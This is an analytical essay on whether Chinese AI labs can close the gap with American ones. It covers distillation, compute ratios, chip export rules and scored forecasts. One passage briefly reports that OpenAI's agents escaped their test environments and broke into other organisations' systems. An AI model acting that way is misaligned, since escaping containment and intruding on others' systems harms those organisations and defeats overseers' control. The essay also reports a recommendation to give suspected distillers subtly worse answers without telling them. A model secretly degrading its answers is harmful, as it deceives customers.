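American labs began restricting access much more tightly in the second half of 2026. Anthropic replaced Claude's visible reasoning with summaries, built classifiers to block extraction attempts, and began requiring proof of identity from suspicious customers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these measures had cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic also said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens that distillers would have paid for.

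The US agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers too and have no way of knowing.

If 4 billion tokens were enough to teach the Qwen models to reason, a lab that once collected hundreds of billions may still have plenty after a 90% cut, though a 99% cut would hurt more. Chinese labs can also switch to another American company's models, as Z.ai did when Fable 5's security safeguards made its outputs less useful. Lambert thought in February that it was nearly impossible to stop distillation completely while US labs sold access to their best models, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

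The tighter limits on access give researchers a natural experiment. If distillation shortens the lag by several months, Chinese models trained after the autumn of 2026 should fall further behind, mainly in agent work and programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too early to be a good test. Moonshot announced it on 24 October, less than two months after Anthropic's new limits on access to reasoning took effect for new accounts, and could have trained it on data collected earlier. A longer lag in later models could also result from the US restrictions in November on Chinese companies' use of rented chips. The clearest evidence that distillation matters would be a lag that grew at the labs accused of it and stayed the same at ByteDance.

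### Why copying alone cannot produce a lead

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News. For a lab that only imitates, this is almost true by definition, because even a perfect student model only matches its teacher. The leading lab also keeps working while the student trains, so the teacher is out of date by the time the student is ready.

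But a lab can choose what to copy. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem in 30% of attempts. If a lab asks for eight attempts at each problem and keeps only the solutions that pass its tests, it will get at least one working solution 94% of the time. A student trained on these solutions may succeed in more than 30% of attempts, because it has copied only the teacher's successes. A lab can also combine teachers, taking programming from one and mathematics from another. According to the US agencies, Moonshot used versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

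In Interconnects, Lambert gives an example of a distilled model surpassing its teacher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus. He thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American frontier this way, but doesn't rule it out. However, Anthropic had full access to the teacher and could decide when to release each model. A Chinese lab that learns from Claude through paid access has neither advantage.

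Bessent's "never" is therefore too strong for a lab that distils and also does its own research. Such a lab could get close cheaply by copying, then move ahead through a new method or more reinforcement learning. It would need its own ideas and compute for that second step. American labs can do the same work starting from stronger models. They can also generate training data with models that no outsider can use, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

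The more distillation shortens the lag, the less a Chinese model's closeness to the frontier shows what its developer could have built without American models to learn from. If the American labs stopped releasing better models, Chinese labs could keep learning from the existing ones until they had nearly caught up. After that, they would have to make each further advance without a better model to learn from, and with a tenth of the American labs' compute.

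## Whether the compute advantage will grow or shrink in effect

If US and Chinese labs improve their methods at the same pace, a constant compute ratio should produce a constant lag. Equal progress was a more plausible assumption when people did all the research. AI systems now do part of it, so a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. A new US rule may leave Chinese labs with fewer chips, but American labs have begun to face delays too.

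### Compute as research labour

In October 2026 Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, estimated that a US lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally good. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so ten times as many researchers don't work ten times as fast. The estimate is close to a square-root rule, under which ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

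AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a 2025 companion essay to the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, has a similar estimate for labour alone. If AI gave a lab a thousand times as many top researchers but no more chips for experiments, progress would speed up only 25-fold. The essay concludes that even two to four times as much human talent in China would barely matter. But if the same relationship holds for small increases, that much extra talent would speed up research by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, about as much as Parrack expects from the American lab's extra chips. The essay's better argument is that China may have no such advantage, because American labs hire from the whole world. Dan Wang makes the same point in Freedom Frequency and adds that many Chinese researchers move to the United States partly for the compute.

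Whether faster research lengthens the lag depends on how quickly ideas spread. The table applies the lag formula to a tenfold compute gap, with the leader's compute growing fourfold a year. In the last column, the follower learns nothing from the leader and does research a third as fast.

| Leader's yearly gain from better methods | Lag if all ideas spread at once | Lag if no ideas spread |
|---|---|---|
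| Threefold | 11 months, steady | 11 months, growing by 3 to 4 months a year |
| Ninefold | 8 months, steady | 8 months, growing by about 5 months a year |

The second row represents AI doubling the pace of research. If ideas spread, the faster pace shortens the lag because the frontier moves faster. If ideas don't spread, the lag starts shorter but grows faster. The claim that compute advantages compound therefore depends on both secrecy and automated research.

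American labs have long had more compute for experiments, but Chinese models' lag did not grow steadily between 2023 and 2026, so ideas must have spread fast enough to cancel most of the advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks they will keep spreading. Isolating researchers on a military base would stop some ideas from spreading, but many of the researchers would quit.

A lab can keep an advantage for a while by using a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview more than three months before the public got Fable 5. During those months, nobody in China could use a comparable model for research. scaling01 suspected in July that American labs were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about releasing systems with dangerous abilities in computer security and weapons. If these delays get longer while the labs keep using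 the models themselves, their research lead could grow without showing up in the public rankings.

However, Chinese researchers use public American models, and their own models are good at some of the relevant work. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which labs need whenever they test a new network design. The leader's private advantage is therefore the difference between its internal model and the best one a Chinese lab can get, and Parrack warns that a spy could eliminate it overnight by stealing the model's weights. He thinks American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state.

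### The rule on rented chips

Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

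Moonshot seems to depend heavily on foreign chips. According to US officials cited in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), the company bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. But the expectation describes the worst case, because the rule allows licences and leaves other routes open.

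For China as a whole, the loss would be smaller. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a million of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents available to Chinese users. Losing all of them would widen a tenfold compute gap to about sixteenfold and add about two months to the lag that the formula predicts. A lab that lost half its compute would fall back by a little over three months.

Those are one-off losses. If a lab's compute halves and then grows as fast as before, the lab reaches every later level about three months late but doesn't fall further behind. The interval between Moonshot's releases would stay at a year only if its compute also grew more slowly from then on. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would then progress at half its old speed and lose about six months every year.

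The estimates of the lag published in November fit the smaller effect. Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed warned that it could reach nine. Adding two months to the measured lag of four to seven months gives Wang's range. But Wang wrote a week before the rule took effect, so his estimate can't include the rule's effects.

The Business Times reports that Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters planned for November, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 will set Z.ai back less than it appears to.

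Larger companies are short of chips too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article blames US chip curbs. The rule on overseas data centres had been in force for only eight days, so older shortages probably explain most of the delay and slowdown.

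The rule has quickly affected the chip market. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Operators in Asia are also looking for American customers, so some of the computing power Chinese labs lose may go to their competitors.

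Nanos and colleagues also describe two gaps in the controls. One is that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The other is smuggling. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's data centres could draw at the end of 2025. If the estimate is right, enforcement against smuggling could matter about as much as the new rule. SemiAnalysis, which published the estimate, sells the data behind it.

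### Huawei and a pooled Chinese project

Huawei would have to replace much of what Chinese labs lose. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad. This leaves more of them for Chinese customers, but it also means Huawei had no spare chips even before the new rule. Its large clusters connect 15,488 chips by optical links, which helps make up for the weakness of each chip. But the AI Futures Project cites an analysis of an earlier Huawei system that needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, even though it used Taiwanese and South Korean parts.

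The essay predicts that China will make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls as poorly as before, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to chipmaking equipment. The compute advantage would then be temporary, and which country benefits from automated research would depend on when that research arrives. The essay predicts that it will arrive in 2027 or 2028, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s.

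The American advantage in chips also depends on having data centers with enough power to run them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States hosted almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, but calls the lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition. So far, American companies are still building very quickly.

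China could close much of the gap at once by giving most of its chips to a single lab. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would start doing this in 2026, putting two thirds of its 15% share of the world's AI compute into one national project. In that forecast, the best American project has 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project. By the lag formula, that advantage gives a lead of two or three months.

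More recent figures make pooling look even more powerful. Two thirds of ChinaTalk's total would be about 1.9 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But this includes chips abroad that the new rule may put out of reach. Without them, the pool would be 1.2 million H100 equivalents, a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips in many places. Companies now use more than half of China's AI compute to serve customers, so Beijing would have to take chips from Doubao and its competitors to train one model. Any pool would also have to keep growing, as OpenAI's compute has.

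Parrack thinks the American compute advantage is secure, but he lists three objections to this view, the first being that Chinese labs could pool their compute. This objection is serious in principle because the United States might be unable to pool in response. So far, though, there is little sign of Chinese labs pooling. In November, Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent were still struggling separately with delays or shortages.

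### What American delays do to the lead

American labs can also lose time through their own mistakes. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Parrack argues that the United States might lose little or no time by deliberately slowing down, because a slower pace might avoid such setbacks.

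A delay of this kind takes a while to affect the measured lag. Suppose Chinese labs reach every level six months after American labs, and the American labs then stop for two months. During those two months, new Chinese models still match American models from six months earlier. The lag falls to four months only when Chinese labs pass the level at which the American labs stopped, six months after the pause began. OpenAI's troubles in the summer and autumn of 2026 would therefore affect the measured lag in 2027. If Chinese labs depend on distilling new American models, they would slow down too, and the lag would fall by less.

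The same is true when American labs speed up. A backward lag measured in late 2026 reflects American progress only up to the spring, so it can't show whether automated research has started to speed up progress since then. The gap in points changes immediately, which makes it a better early warning.

Parrack thinks the United States can afford to slow down because its real advantage is several years' worth of compute, rather than a few months of research. This argument has some merit. If an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese lab paused until the Chinese lab had fully caught up, it could then use its chips for a larger training run. If both labs' methods were equally good, that run should put the American lab about six months ahead again. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but says Washington would also have to secure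 restraint from China in return.

His second objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. This seems the more dangerous case, because the American lab would then lose the chip advantage it was relying on to recover. By IFP's estimates, unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 alone could nearly eliminate the American advantage in new chips. His third objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and accidentally let China get ahead. Outsiders know little about Chinese labs' unreleased models, so this risk grows as the lead shrinks.

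### Forecasts and their record

Few people have published forecasts precise enough to score, and most of those concern 2027 or later.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025: China 3 to 6 months behind through 2028 | China pools its chips from 2026 and US enforcement stays weak | Lag close to this range, but no sign of pooling |
| scaling01, July 2026: a Chinese model at Mythos Preview's level by March 2027 | National ECI trends continue | Open |
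| scaling01, July 2026: Chinese models pass American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027 | Trends on that index continue | Open, but the gap looks wider |
| Anthropic, 2026: US 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 | Tight controls on chips and distillation | Open, with the conditions partly met |

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a three-to-six-month gap was fairly accurate. It overlaps with most estimates for 2026, though the US government puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. But the forecast rested partly on China pooling its compute in a single project, which apparently has not happened. The essay also assumed that the United States had five times China's compute, while recent estimates range from seven to eleven times. With less compute and no pooling, Chinese labs should have been further behind than forecast. The AI Futures Project may have underestimated what they could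 gain from better methods and distillation.

RAND argued in May 2025 that export controls would hurt China's AI industry as a whole more than they would hurt any single training run. That has held up well, since Chinese labs kept producing strong flagship models but lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted to use them. In January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap with US models might be widening. He was partly right, because the gap has since grown in ECI points but has barely changed in months.

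People who follow Chinese models closely were slightly too optimistic about K3. Before Epoch AI's first results arrived, scaling01 would have guessed an ECI of 156 to 157, and his readers expected 158 to 159. The preliminary score was 155.5, although its margin of error extends up to 158.

His forecast for OpenAI was too low. He measured its trend at 14.3 points a year, but OpenAI gained about 15 points in the seven months between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's trend was 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included. At that rate, Anthropic would go from Mythos Preview's estimated 161 in April to 176 in early November, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

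The next forecast that can be checked is when a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview. Extrapolating the national trend lines gives 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's release, with a 90% range of about nine to fourteen months. The trends for individual labs are steeper or start higher, so they give earlier dates of 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December 2026 for Z.ai, both just under nine months after the release. The two labs' ranges together run from 6.6 to 12.5 months.

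Both December dates now look too early. GLM-5.5 is not due before 2027, and at Moonshot's usual pace, its next major model would come out in January at the earliest. If Kimi K3.1 Pro followed Moonshot's trend, it would score about 159, two points short of the target. A Chinese lab could still meet the forecast if K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.4 turned out better than that.

If the same two trends continue, Chinese models would match Fable 5.2's score of 174 between October and December 2027, eleven to thirteen months after its release. That forward lag is about three months longer than the one for Mythos Preview, even if Chinese labs keep improving as fast as they did before the new restrictions.

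The prediction that Chinese models will take the lead in late 2027 applies only to the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, scaling01 found no date at which the trends cross. He also calculated that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. When Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version in October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, but Moonshot has little time to close that gap before February. SemiAnalysis found that the lag has been shrinking. If that trend continued, the lag would be two or three months in the next era, but no measurement since the summer suggests that it will.

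Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead implies a very large gap in effective compute. If the frontier's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a one-year lead requires 12 times the follower's effective compute, and a two-year lead requires 144 times. A tenfold advantage in chips is nearly enough for a one-year lead, but only if Chinese labs lose whatever they now gain from better methods and distillation. A two-year lead also requires American labs to get about 14 times as much effective compute from each chip as Chinese labs do, or a far larger gap in chips than today's.

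That would take strict controls for several years. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group compares robust enforcement with a transactional approach to China and considers a middle path more likely than either.
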